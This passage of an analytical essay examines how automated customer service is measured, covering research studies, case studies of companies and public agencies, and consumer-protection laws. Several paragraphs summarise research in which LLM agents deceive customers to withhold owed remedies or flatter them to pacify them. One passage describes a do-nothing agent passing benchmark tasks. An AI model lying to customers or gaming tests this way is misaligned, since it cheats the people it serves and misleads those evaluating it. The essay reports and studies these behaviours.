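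These results are an early warning and don't measure what happens in real customer service. Williams and colleagues simulated the users, and the models they tested are now old and small, although harmful behaviour also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They chose situations where they expected trouble, and none of those situations involved a claim for money.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

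Later work suggests that a company may start with a model that already tends to soothe people. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users or agree with them. One study it covers tested 11 models and found that they protected users' self-image more than humans did, by 45 percentage points on average. The human preference datasets that developers use for training also rewarded such replies.

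Researchers disagree about where sycophancy comes from. Many blame training on human preferences, and recent theoretical work shows how such training can amplify biases in the ratings. But one study found sycophancy in models that had not gone through this stage, while a check on OpenAI's base models did not find it. If sycophancy is partly present before preference training, a company couldn't remove it just by ignoring customer ratings.

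Sycophancy can also favour the customer, since an agent that always agrees might pay whatever she demands. To pacify her, the agent has to please her and still withhold the money. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* comes close to measuring this, because its software records whether the agent delivered the remedy, regardless of what it told the customer. A lie generally counted as successful if the customer didn't catch it and the agent withheld what the company owed. The benchmark also includes 48 cases in which refusal is correct, so a model can't do well by paying everyone.

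*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* reports that, with only a business incentive to withhold the remedy, the 11 models that lied most did so in about 38% of conversations, whether the customer was trusting or wary. But about 58% of the lies told to trusting customers succeeded, compared with 18% of those told to wary ones. A difference in this direction was expected, because the simulated customers followed rules under which trusting ones checked fewer claims. Still, it means a company with a good reputation could pacify more people with the same agent.

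In one of the training experiments, a model trained on conversations graded for deception lied about as often as before under the business incentive, but its lies under neutral instructions succeeded more often. An audit that counted only lies told under that incentive would have missed this change.

An agent can also try to calm a customer with a small payment. Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, built 2,500 simulated complaints from real exchanges on the social network X. The simulated customers revealed the details of their problems gradually. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, offered goodwill money in its first reply in 92% of conversations, when the customer had revealed less than a fifth of the details. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the two best performers, usually waited longer, but it still made its first offer by the second reply in 79% of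 conversations. A payment offered this early may be more or less than the customer's loss, because the agent doesn't yet have enough details to work out the loss.

The same experiment shows that customers can accept less fair outcomes more often than fairer ones. In all five industries tested, customers accepted the outcome more often from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B than from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. With airlines, the rates were 71% for Llama and 61% for Gemini. But in every industry Llama offered less than half as much goodwill money on average, and the AI judge rated its outcomes as less fair. A company that chose between these two models by counting satisfied customers would pick the one that treated them worse. Both models are well behind the current best, and the scenarios didn't include company policies or payment records that would settle what each customer was owed.

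Ng and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, in two stages. It first copied good examples of complaint handling, then learned from pairs of better and worse replies, which the researchers had screened to correct faults such as offering money too soon.

| Qwen3-8B | Treatment of the customer (out of 5) | Fairness of the outcome (out of 5) | Customers who agreed | Average goodwill offered |
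|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.85 | 3.23 | 79% | 86 |
| After the first stage | 3.39 | 3.68 | 91% | 51 |
| After the second stage | 3.69 | 3.60 | 96% | 45 |

Training as a whole made the outcomes fairer and cheaper, so an agent can learn to please customers without treating them worse. In the second stage, though, customers agreed more often and got less money, while the fairness score fell by 0.08 points, which may be chance. A company that tracked only agreement and cost would have seen only improvement in the second stage, even if the fairness score had fallen much further.

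## What happened when companies and public agencies automated their help lines

Researchers who simulate complaints can decide in advance what each customer is owed. When a real organisation automates its help line, outsiders usually see only the figures it chooses to publish, such as how many conversations the bot handled. A union or an auditor sometimes obtains better figures later.

### Klarna

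Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, added an AI assistant to its customer service chat in early 2024. FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* reproduces the company's announcement from a month later. According to the announcement, the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna also said that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents, that they finished in under two minutes instead of 11, and that repeat inquiries had dropped by 25%.

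The drop in repeat inquiries is the most useful of these figures, although some of it may come from customers who gave up. Some conversations may also be shorter because people closed the window in frustration.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight when it reorganised its customer service, and that quality had fallen as a result. He said Klarna would hire people again so that customers could always reach a human. Siemiatkowski had reason to defend the project, so his admission is believable, but it doesn't establish how far quality fell or whether the assistant or the staff cuts caused the decline.

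Klarna has kept using AI since then. *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* (Chum, 2026) describes a company that found it needed experts for complicated cases. Its title, Polish for "Klarna laid off 700 employees", misstates the original claim, in which 700 was an estimate of workload, not a count of dismissals. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) announced a personal assistant on WhatsApp and iMessage in November and opened a waiting list for it. It remains unknown how many customers with a valid complaint got redress before the customer service assistant arrived, during its first year and after the rehiring.

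### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank told its workers' union that it would cut 90 roles. It planned to replace 45 of them with a voice bot on its customer inquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure* reports the bank's claim that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. A spokesman said the technology was making it easier and faster for customers to get help, according to Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025).

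The staff who answered the phones disagreed. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* describes rising call volumes, offers of overtime and team leaders taking calls. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because, it says, the bank refused to be open about its call volumes.

In August the bank reversed the job cuts and confirmed to Information Age that it had been wrong to declare the 45 jobs redundant. *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), an Investing.com summary of a newspaper report, adds that the bank conceded workloads had increased. The bank's chief executive, Matt Comyn, said it had apologised to the staff and offered them the choice of staying or leaving with a payout.

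Both sides may have been right about the calls. Suppose customers used to make 20,000 calls a week and now make 23,000, and the bot takes 2,000 of them. The bank can truthfully say that the bot took 2,000 calls away from its staff, but the staff now answer 21,000, which is 1,000 more than before. The bank's mistake would then be to assume that its staff had less work because the bot was taking some of the calls.

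The dispute was about jobs, so its outcome doesn't show that the bot served callers badly. We still don't know whether the people behind those 2,000 calls a week got what they wanted. The bank corrected its claim about workload fairly quickly, perhaps because its employees could see the queue. They couldn't see what happened to callers who spoke only to the bot.

### Verizon

The American phone company Verizon moved its live chat to AI in 2026. Sohail, in *Verizon Replacing Its Customer Service Personnel With AI*, called the bot's replies low-quality and reported that they were enraging customers. CX Today's *AI Agents Could Displace ‘A Large Percentage’ of Customer Service Jobs* reports that Verizon's chief executive, Dan Schulman, expects the change to go further and that the company has set aside $20 million for retraining.

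The most detailed complaint resembles the dispute over the $40 late fee but involves more money. A Reddit user quoted by PhoneArena, a phone news site, said Verizon had charged them about $500 for equipment they had already returned, then cut off their phone because they hadn't paid. The tracking record showed that Verizon had received the equipment. With no working phone, the customer could only use the chat, which didn't fix the problem, and they eventually left. If the account is accurate, Verizon had the evidence to settle the complaint. But this is one person's account, so we can't tell from it how often this happens.

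Other evidence mostly concerns what people prefer. In a PhoneArena poll, 98.56% of 3,885 votes favoured a human agent over an AI one, but the voters were readers who chose to take part. According to the site, Verizon's own report acknowledges that customers dislike AI service. PhoneArena's *Verizon gives customers another reason to be angry* also mentions the company's claim of more than 90% accuracy. That could mean recognising what the customer wants, giving a correct answer or fixing the problem, and only the last would be a resolution rate.

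It is unclear what customer service Verizon now offers. In 2025 it promised round-the-clock live chat and a single expert to handle each complex case until it was resolved, according to CXM's *Verizon Assigns Dedicated Experts Until Problems Are Fixed*. Renascence's *Verizon Drops Online Chat Support After Layoffs* (2026), an unconfirmed report from a consultancy, claims that the company has since closed its online chat.

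So the public evidence about Verizon's AI chat is still customers' anger against it and an unexplained percentage in its favor. Verizon could provide better evidence by counting the wrong charges it refunded before and after the change. It could also compare how many customers left Verizon after chatting with the bot and after chatting with a person about the same kind of problem.

### AI that helps the human agent

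The strongest evidence of success comes from a system in which customers still talked to staff. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support agents at a company that sells business software. An AI assistant read each chat as it happened and suggested replies, which the agent could use, change or ignore. The company gave the assistant to different agents at different times, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who didn't yet.

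With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained about 30%, while the best agents worked slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. The share of chats that ended in a resolution rose by only about one percentage point, so most of the gain came from speed. Customers also asked to speak to a manager about 25% less often.

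The drop in requests for a manager is less likely to mean that customers had given up asking than it would be on a line that kept them away from people. Every customer in the study was already talking to a person, and the resolution rate didn't fall. However, the study relies on the company's own records of what counted as resolved. Its data come from 2020 and 2021, and the assistant used a model far weaker than current ones, so the results may understate what such tools can do now.

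PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports that advisers at the cosmetics company used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to issue a discount code, and now type a request instead. The 64% refers only to the time staff spend on a case. Customers are probably served just as well by the faster process, but the figure doesn't measure that.

### Social Security's phone line

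The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, runs the closest thing to a recent automated help line with independently checked results. Its users can't go to a competitor. The agency's national phone line received about 94 million calls in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The SSA moved the line to a new platform in August 2024. The platform includes a chatbot that answers 74 common questions, and callers can also use automated menus to order a replacement Medicare card or check a claim.

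The Social Security Administration announced large improvements in 2025. Senator Elizabeth Warren doubted the figures, and the agency's commissioner, Frank Bisignano, agreed to an audit. A spokesperson told Axios' *Scoop* (2025) that career staff had prepared the numbers using a long-standing method. The inspector general's resulting report, *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025), concludes that the published figures were accurate and that service had improved.

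Accurate figures can still mislead callers about how long they will wait. The agency's main measure is the average speed of answer. If the expected wait is longer than five minutes, the system offers a callback, and the average counts anyone who accepts the first offer as having waited zero minutes. The inspector general's office also reported the waits that this average leaves out.

| Average | October 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
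|---|---|---|---|
| Published speed of answer | 13 minutes | 30 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Wait for callers who stayed on hold | 51 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Wait for a callback | 1 hour 49 minutes | 2 hours 32 minutes | 1 hour 2 minutes |

The effect over the whole year is easy to reproduce. Employees answered 9.3 million callers who had stayed on hold and called back another 23.8 million. Briefly's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*, a digest of a news story, gives the average hold as 59 minutes. The average callback took 109 minutes. In millions of callers,

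counting callbacks as zero: (9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 0) ÷ 33.1 = 17 minutes

counting the actual wait: (9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 109) ÷ 33.1 = 95 minutes

The first result is close to the 15 minutes the agency calculated. Callers can do other things while they wait for a callback instead of staying on hold, so 95 minutes overstates the burden. But the agency doesn't tell callers how long they will wait, and it cancels any callbacks it hasn't made by the end of the day.

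The SSA's other headline figure was that it had "served" 68 million callers, 65% more than the year before. Automation handled 35 million of them. It had handled about 300,000 calls a month in the previous year and now handled almost 2.9 million, or roughly 31 million more over the year. The total number served rose by about 27 million, so on these figures automation accounts for the entire increase, and employees served about 4 million fewer people than before. This comparison is rough because the auditors did not check the earlier year's data and the agency had changed platforms. The SSA also discovered in April 2025 that it had been counting each automated response rather than each call, so some of the earlier monthly figures may be too high.

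Some of those 35 million callers certainly got what they wanted, such as a new Medicare card. Others may have asked about a missing payment, heard a general answer and hung up. The agency counts callers as abandoning the automated system if they hang up without giving a response or completing a task, so someone who gets a useless answer may well count as served. In the agency's post-call survey, 87% of respondents said it had resolved their issue at the first contact, but callers who spoke only to the automated system don't receive the survey. They can leave comments on the agency's website.

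About 25 million calls ended without service. Callers hung up, missed their callback, never got one or heard a busy message. The average wait times don't include these calls.

Even so, service did improve, the best-verified success among these cases. Waits fell both for callers who stayed on hold and for those who chose a callback, so the improvement wasn't an artefact of counting callbacks as zero. Calls abandoned in the queue fell from 1.6 million in October 2024 to 911,000 in September 2025. Automation doesn't explain all of the improvement. In July 2025 the agency began assigning about 1,000 employees from its local offices to the phones each day, and the average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 in a month. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) describes worries that local offices would suffer. SSA managers said they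 had seen no major problems there, but the auditors did not examine the offices.

In its reply, the Social Security Administration (2025) emphasised that the audit had confirmed its metrics and credited its technology. Bisignano had earlier told lawmakers that the agency changed what it published to avoid discouraging people from calling. It posted hold and callback times on its website in March 2025 and had removed them by July. In 2026 it was still reporting the average speed of answer, which GovCIO Media gives as 8 minutes.

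### The tax agency's Level of Service

For more than 20 years, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) judged its phone lines by a measure called Level of Service. This was roughly the share of callers seeking a human on its main lines who reached one. The IRS reported 88% for the 2024 filing season, when most Americans file their tax returns. TIGTA's *Telephone Level of Service and Average Wait Times Do Not Fully Reflect* (2025), an audit by the agency's inspector general, compares this figure with others that the IRS collected but did not widely report.

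| Lines and period | Level of Service | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 33 main lines, 2024 filing season | 88% | 3 minutes |
| All 60 staffed lines, 2024 filing season | 63% | 8 minutes |
| 33 main lines, whole fiscal year | 65% | 8 minutes |

The omitted lines include those for tax debts and audits, where the average wait was 19 minutes. The measure also doesn't capture whether a call solved the caller's problem. Employees transferred about 33% of calls, unresolved, to at least one other employee, although some of those transfers were necessary, for example to find an interpreter.

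TIGTA recommended that the IRS publicise both figures all year, along with wait times on every staffed line. The IRS refused, saying that Level of Service doesn't provide information about the taxpayer's experience of calling, and that publishing wait times for so many lines would confuse the public. The first objection is odd, since the agency's commissioner had used the measure to tell the Senate how well the filing season was going.

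The National Taxpayer Advocate, Erin Collins, who heads an independent office within the IRS, has called the measure "materially misleading". She also argues that it makes other services worse. Employees have to sit ready to answer calls quickly, and they can't switch easily between the phones and taxpayers' letters, so people who wrote in could wait longer when the agency tried to improve its phone score. In January the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2026) reported that phone staff had spent as much as 34% of their time during filing seasons waiting for a call, which came to nearly 1.3 million hours in the 2023 season.

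The Taxpayer Advocate Service has given two accounts of how the measure treats automated calls, and they don't quite agree. Its *Improve Taxpayer Access to Telephone and In-Person Assistance* objects that the 88% included callers who wanted a person but whom the IRS sent to an automated response. In June, the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2026) said the measure excluded calls routed to automation and calls from people who hung up before joining a queue. On either account, sending a caller to an automated response apparently doesn't lower the IRS's score.

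The IRS replaced the measure in January 2026. Bisignano, who now runs the IRS as well as the SSA, told staff that the old metrics were opaque and distracted from solving taxpayers' problems. The Spokesman-Review reports that the agency will track speed of answer, abandoned calls and time on the line. These measures are useful, but like the old one, they don't track how many problems are solved.

According to Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*, the direct replacement is an "Assistor Service Rate", which adds live chats to the old calculation. The IRS also planned a broader measure for October 2026:

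customer response rate = (calls and chats answered + paper cases closed) ÷ (calls and chats received + paper cases received)

The agency describes this as the percentage of inquiries "resolved", but someone who reaches an employee and doesn't get their problem solved raises the rate as much as someone who does. Including letters should at least reduce the incentive to neglect them. Collins's office thinks the measure could work if the IRS also tests whether it resolved each taxpayer's issue.

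### Did the tax agency's bots solve problems?

TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) comes closest to answering this, but it covers only chat in the division that collects overdue taxes, and the auditors didn't test the phone bots. The division's chatbot uses preset answers rather than generative AI, and taxpayers can move from it to a chat with an employee.

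The auditors typed 53 terms into the chatbot's search box. The bot failed to recognise or responded poorly to 44 of them, and in some cases it returned computer code. Its menus worked better, with faults such as broken links in 29 of 206 routes. The Spanish version had no search box.

When IRS employees finish a live chat, they record how it ended. One code, "resolved or deflected", covers both chats where they answered the taxpayer's question and chats where they referred the taxpayer to another part of the IRS. Even with referrals included, the reports for 2023 and 2024 classed only 46% of live chats as resolved. The other 54% includes 136,838 chats that taxpayers left before an employee joined, which the IRS doesn't count when it assesses the service. Without them, the resolved share would be 58%. The records contain so many errors that neither percentage is reliable.

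The IRS also asked people who had used only the chatbot whether the information had helped. The bot thanked them and said the agency was collecting their answers to improve its service. Officials admitted to the auditors that nobody collected or reviewed the answers. When Collins's office, the Taxpayer Advocate Service, asked for a measure of whether the bots resolve taxpayers' issues, the IRS replied that it already gathers survey data on its chatbots and voice bots. That wasn't true of the chatbot the auditors examined, though it may be true in other divisions. The office had first asked for such measures by the end of fiscal year 2024.

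In an internal document, IRS officials attributed a drop in phone demand to the chatbots. TIGTA found that they couldn't substantiate this, because the IRS had never analysed how chat affected calls. People who stopped calling may have found their answers online, given up, or had no tax problem that year.

The IRS agreed to all nine of the auditors' recommendations and says it has fixed the broken links and the poor responses. CPA Practice Advisor's *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* quotes a written reply from Lia Colbert, who heads the division responsible. She defended the programme, saying that it reduces waiting times and now serves millions of taxpayers a year. Another audit, described in Journal of Accountancy's *About a quarter of callers to two IRS lines got poor service*, found problems with human service too. TIGTA listened to 200 recorded calls and judged that about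 a quarter of the callers had not received good service.

### When a drop in calls means fewer problems

A simple count of what happens to calls explains why a drop is hard to interpret:

calls staff answer = calls received − calls automation handles − calls abandoned − busy signals

For the SSA in 2025, this equation, in millions of calls, is 33 = 94 − 35 − 23 − 3. If staff answer fewer calls, callers may have fewer problems. But the bot may also be keeping more calls from reaching staff, whether or not it helps the callers, or more people may be hanging up. The Commonwealth Bank apparently mistook a rise in calls kept by its bot for a fall in its employees' workload.

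The number of calls received is a better guide, because an organisation can't lower it just by adding a bot to the line. But it can still fall while service gets worse. During the 2026 filing season the IRS received 48.1 million calls, 4% fewer than the year before, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service. An official scored on call volume could present this as progress. Over the same period, employees answered 20% fewer calls, 9.9 million in total, and the average hold time rose from 8 minutes to 14. Some taxpayers may have stopped calling because they didn't expect to get through.

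Calls can also rise for reasons unrelated to bad service. The SSA received many more calls in early 2025, which it attributed to a law Congress had passed increasing payments to many retired public employees. The law affected more than 3.2 million people. If the SSA had been scored on reducing calls, its score would have dropped because Congress had raised people's benefits.

None of these organisations has published evidence that a fall in contacts came from a fall in problems, though that may sometimes happen. These cases can't show how often automation fails, because journalists report reversals and angry customers more readily than a bot that resets passwords successfully, and auditors tend to look where someone already suspects trouble. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could identify a real improvement because they counted resolved problems as well as the time staff spent on them. The SSA's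 auditors could confirm shorter waits because the phone system recorded them, but neither they nor the agency could say how many of the 35 million people who dealt only with automation got what they had called about.

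## Laws, audits and tools that tie the score to the remedy

An organisation can follow up with customers, audit closed cases or test its software to find out whether its automated system helped people. Several governments have also passed or proposed laws that let customers bypass the software. These laws mostly guarantee access to a person but don't guarantee that the person will put anything right.

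A score can measure redress directly. For wrong late fees,

remedy rate = wrong charges returned ÷ wrong charges made

In the earlier example, a bank refunded 300 of February's 1,000 wrong charges and none of April's. Its remedy rate was 30% in February and 0% in April, so April looks worse even though it had fewer complaints. The bank could still raise this rate by admitting to fewer mistakes, so someone independent has to decide which charges were wrong.

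### Following up silent customers

In the example of 1,000 people who start with a bot, 550 leave and never return. The bot helped 400 of them and failed the other 150, or 27%. Suppose the company surveys a random 200 of the 550, and 120 reply. If 24 of those still have their problem, the failure rate among people who replied is 20%. This is too low because people who gave up on the bot were also less likely to reply.

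The company can work out how far wrong the survey might be. If all 80 people who didn't reply were helped, the failure rate is 24 ÷ 200, or 12%. If none of them were, it is 104 ÷ 200, or 52%. To narrow that range, the company can phone some of the 80 or, when the problem is a refund, check their accounts.

A follow-up survey detects abandonment but, like any question put to customers, often misses pacification. The company can also ask whether the agent was polite instead of whether the money arrived, or exclude people who don't reply from the calculation. Even a survey run honestly doesn't oblige the company to reopen the cases it finds.

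Tracking return contacts across chat, phone, email and social media catches failures that tracking a single channel misses, but only if the tracking period is long enough. A customer who has been promised a refund may wait for her next monthly statement before she complains again. If the period is only 72 hours or seven days, her case will have been counted as a success by then. Two billing cycles would be a better period for complaints about late fees.

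A company can reduce return contacts without helping anyone if it makes every channel equally useless. It can also lose track of people if its phone system demands an account number and hangs up on callers who don't have one, because it can't match those calls to earlier chats.

### Auditing closed cases

An auditor can pick closed cases at random, use the records to work out what the company owed each customer, and check whether it paid. This catches bots that report refunds they never made and bots that get customers to drop valid claims by citing rules that don't exist.

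The sample doesn't have to be large. An auditor who checks 100 of the 700 conversations that ended inside the bot in the example will find about 43 unresolved, give or take 10. If the auditor checks 300 cases from a much larger file and finds no failures, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the cases in the file are failures.

Which records an auditor checks matters more than how many. An audit of complaints can't find customers who never complained, and in January only 200 of the bank's 1,000 wrongly charged customers complained. An auditor who compares each late fee with the payment date can find all 1,000.

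A company can pass an audit without helping anyone if it chooses the cases itself or if the auditor checks only whether staff followed company policy. For example, staff will pass if they follow a policy of refusing refunds that the law requires. Even a finding that the figures are accurate may mean little, as with Social Security's published waiting times.

### Testing where the money ends up

Companies can also test an agent before customers use it. Tau-bench, which researchers at the AI company Sierra published in 2024, gives an agent a rule book, a customer database and tools for changing that database. A language model plays the customer, following instructions the agent can't see. When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the state it should be in.

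In a test based on our customer's complaint, the correct final state would be one credit of $40 and no other changes. An agent that credited $25, credited $40 twice or only promised a refund would fail, however pleased the simulated customer was. Checking the final state gives the test an important advantage over AI graders that read only the transcript.

Tau-bench also measures consistency, by giving an agent the same task several times and recording how often it succeeds every time. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent,

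chance of eight successes in a row = 0.9⁸ = 43%

For a bank, that means a good chance that at least one of eight customers with the same valid claim goes without a refund.

GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, completed fewer than half of the tasks in tau-bench when the benchmark was released. A 2025 successor, τ²-bench, added phone-support problems in which the customer also has to act, for example by changing a setting. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 solved 98.7% of these. An agent that can't refund a wrong fee today may therefore be limited more by its permissions than by its ability.

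An unhelpful system can score well. Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues showed in 2025 that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of tau-bench's airline tasks, because the correct outcome in those tasks was to leave the database unchanged. A bot that never pays anyone would likewise be right about every invalid claim. Testers can expose such a bot by reporting results for valid and invalid claims separately.

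The expected final state can also be wrong. Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.5 model failed an airline task because it found a solution the test's designers hadn't foreseen. The rules barred flight changes on a basic economy ticket but allowed cabin upgrades, so the model upgraded the cabin first and then changed the flight.

The most obvious way for a company to misuse such a test is to run it with the refund tool switched on, then deploy the agent with the tool switched off. To know what customers will experience, a buyer has to test the agent with the permissions it will have in service, then audit real cases.

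### California's right to ask for a person

California's governor signed Assembly Bill 1609 on September 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These businesses may not present a chatbot as a human, and they must disclose that it is software if a reasonable person would probably be misled.

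During its regular business hours, a covered company must let customers ask for a human in every channel it uses for customer service. A menu option or an ordinary spoken request is enough. The company must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or give her a specific appointment within one business day. After she reaches someone, the company must try to keep any further wait under 15 minutes and the total wait under an hour.

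These duties address the doom loop and limit how long a company can keep a customer moving between queues. A company could still comply without helping her. It could offer her an appointment while she is at work, or promptly connect her to someone who reads her the same help article.

A company meets the "good faith" standard if it uses commercially reasonable practices designed to achieve compliance, so a sensible staffing plan may protect it even when many customers wait longer than 15 minutes. The time limits don't apply to requests that arrive by email, web form or voicemail.

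The law may not protect several groups of customers. It exempts hospitals for most communications about care and billing. It also exempts credit reporting agencies, although credit reporting made up more than four-fifths of the complaints the CFPB received in 2024. Its definition of "services" excludes those with a free version, which may leave out even people who pay for the upgraded version. The law determines a customer's residence by account address, so it is unclear whether it protects someone who has no account with the company.

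Only public prosecutors can enforce the law. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The text doesn't specify whether each customer who can't reach a person counts as a separate violation. In the earlier example, the bank saved $48 each time a customer gave up, before any loss of future business. If prosecutors can count each customer separately, a $10,000 penalty for more than one in 208 of them would cancel the saving. But if a year of bad service counts as one violation, the penalty is trivial for a company of this size.

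In *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots*, Doctorow (2026) argues that companies use AI for work they don't care about doing well, including customer service. His title somewhat overstates what Californians have gained. The law isn't in force yet, it requires an effort rather than a result, and customers can't sue under it if the effort fails.

### What the objections changed

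The bill began with much stricter limits. In January, the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026), who wrote the bill, announced that it would require companies to provide a live representative within five minutes of a request by chat or phone.

In March, Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), a comment from a free-market think tank, objected to the five-minute limit and to a ten-minute cap on total hold time. The foundation accepted that customers struggle to reach people, but called the limits too rigid and argued that gaps in enforcement would undermine the bill's goals. By April 14, legislators had changed the requirement to a good-faith effort within 15 minutes and exempted certain utilities, according to the California Assembly's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026). The final cap on total waiting is an hour instead of ten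 minutes.

Opposition to the bill continued. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), which analyzes the June version, lists 22 opponents, including the California Chamber of Commerce and associations of bankers, insurers and debt collectors. It sets out the arguments of one opponent, an industry group called Internet Works, which said the bill would impose the same rules on very different services, discourage useful AI tools and force companies to provide phone support even where secure online tools are safer.

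Some of these objections were already much weaker, because the June version excluded services with a free option and didn't require a phone line from companies that had none. The duty to provide a person applies to phone service as well as chatbots, so it doesn't place a special burden on chatbots, and a company can't avoid it by removing its bot.

Internet Works also raised a more serious objection, that time limits would push agents to hurry instead of solving problems. The law limits how long customers wait, not how long agents may talk to them, so a company that hires enough staff can comply without rushing anyone. A company that doesn't hire has to shorten calls or take people off other work. The IRS had a similar problem when it kept employees waiting for calls while letters piled up. In California, the neglected work would probably be email, which the 15-minute limit doesn't cover.

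The sponsor, a district of the Communications Workers of America, had its own interest, because the union gains if companies employ more people to answer calls. The committee's analysis relies mainly on evidence about what customers prefer, which doesn't show that more of them would get their problems solved by a person. In one company's survey of 594 consumers, for example, 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately.

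A late change to a date in the bill could matter more than the arguments. The June version excused companies from providing phone service if they had none on January 1, 2026, a date that had already passed. The final law uses January 1, 2027. A company could therefore close its phone line in the last months of 2026 and avoid having to offer one, provided customers can still reach a person promptly some other way.

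### Spain and the European Union

Spain's Law 10/2025 goes further than California's by requiring companies to deal with complaints within 15 working days. It covers large companies and suppliers of essential services such as water, energy and telecoms, which must comply by December 28, 2026. They must also offer a person to customers who ask for one, answer 95% of those calls in under three minutes and have outsiders audit their service.

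The deadline applies to complaints that a company would otherwise leave open until the customer gives up. But a company can meet it by refusing a valid claim on the fourteenth day, and an auditor who checks only dates and waiting times would approve. A company can also meet the 95% target while neglecting the callers it chooses. If 20,000 callers a week ask for a person, 1,000 of them can wait indefinitely, and all 1,000 could be disputing a bill.

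The European Union's right is narrower. Directive 2023/2673, which has applied since June 19, 2026, covers financial contracts that consumers make at a distance, such as online. If a company explains its product through online tools such as a chatbot, the consumer has a right to human intervention before signing, and it must be in the same language as the information supplied with the contract. After signing, the right applies only in "duly justified cases".

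This protects someone who is about to take out a credit card and can't get a clear answer about its fees. Our customer already has the card, so she would have to show that her case is justified. Even then, the right is part of a duty to give adequate explanations, so a bank employee could explain the late fee perfectly and still not refund the $40.

### New York City's proposed rule

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule against doom loops on October 20, 2026. City officials called it the first of its kind in the country, according to Sundaram (2026) in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*. Gold (2026) wrote in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York* that the city could be the first to protect consumers from such loops. California had signed AB 1609 three weeks earlier. Its food delivery law, signed in October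 2025, also requires platforms to connect customers promptly with a human when automation can't resolve their issue, Restaurant Dive reported.

The city's proposal goes further than AB 1609 in one respect, because it covers what the software tells people. According to Brinsa's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (2026), a company that promises customer service would break the rule if it repeatedly and unreasonably sent people to menus that didn't address their problem, or gave them irrelevant or wrong answers. A bot that sent our customer the same article three times might well break the rule. Companies would also have to disclose at the start that the customer isn't dealing with a human. This applies to phone menus as well as chatbots, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*.

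The proposal doesn't strictly require companies to provide a human agent. If a company offers no route to one, the city will presume it is breaking the rule, and the company has to prove otherwise. A suitable route is a single step, such as pressing 0, that puts the customer in a queue with an estimated wait. When nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the company can offer one of seven alternatives, including an email address, a contact form or a callback.

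For some people, another way to contact the company would be enough. Brinsa quotes a public comment from a customer who had to yell at a pharmacy's AI phone system for more than four minutes to leave a message about a prescription. This customer wanted only a voicemail inbox. Another contact method may help someone with a disputed bill less, since a company could accept her contact form, reply on time and refuse again.

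The proposed fines are $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each one after that. They are smaller than California's, but the department can also sue for restitution under the city's consumer protection law, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's advice to companies. Restitution would be closer to redress than a fine, because it could return money to the customers who lost it. The department also has subpoena power, which could help it get internal documents showing whether a company created obstacles on purpose.

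The city needs a rule because, according to WilmerHale, the department can't currently challenge a practice as unconscionable until it has gone through a long rulemaking process. The UNCAP Act, a city bill introduced on November 12, would let it do so without that process.

The city cited research by a centre at Columbia Law School and the advocacy group Protect Borrowers, according to the group's *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026). It scheduled a public hearing for November 19, and the rule was still a proposal on November 17. Samuel Levine, the department's commissioner, told reporters that the start date would depend on the number of comments and that companies would get time to adapt.

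### A person who can't grant the refund

AB 1609 defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides service or support on the company's behalf. The agent can be a contractor, and the definition doesn't require any authority to pay customers. The first-level agents at the Indian call centre that Dukes and Zhu described, who couldn't give refunds, would meet it.

Quick access can still help if someone further up can pay. In the simplified version of Dukes and Zhu's model, the bank's best policy depends on the highest hassle cost that any customer faces in reaching a manager:

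amount the first agent holds back = maximum hassle cost ÷ 2

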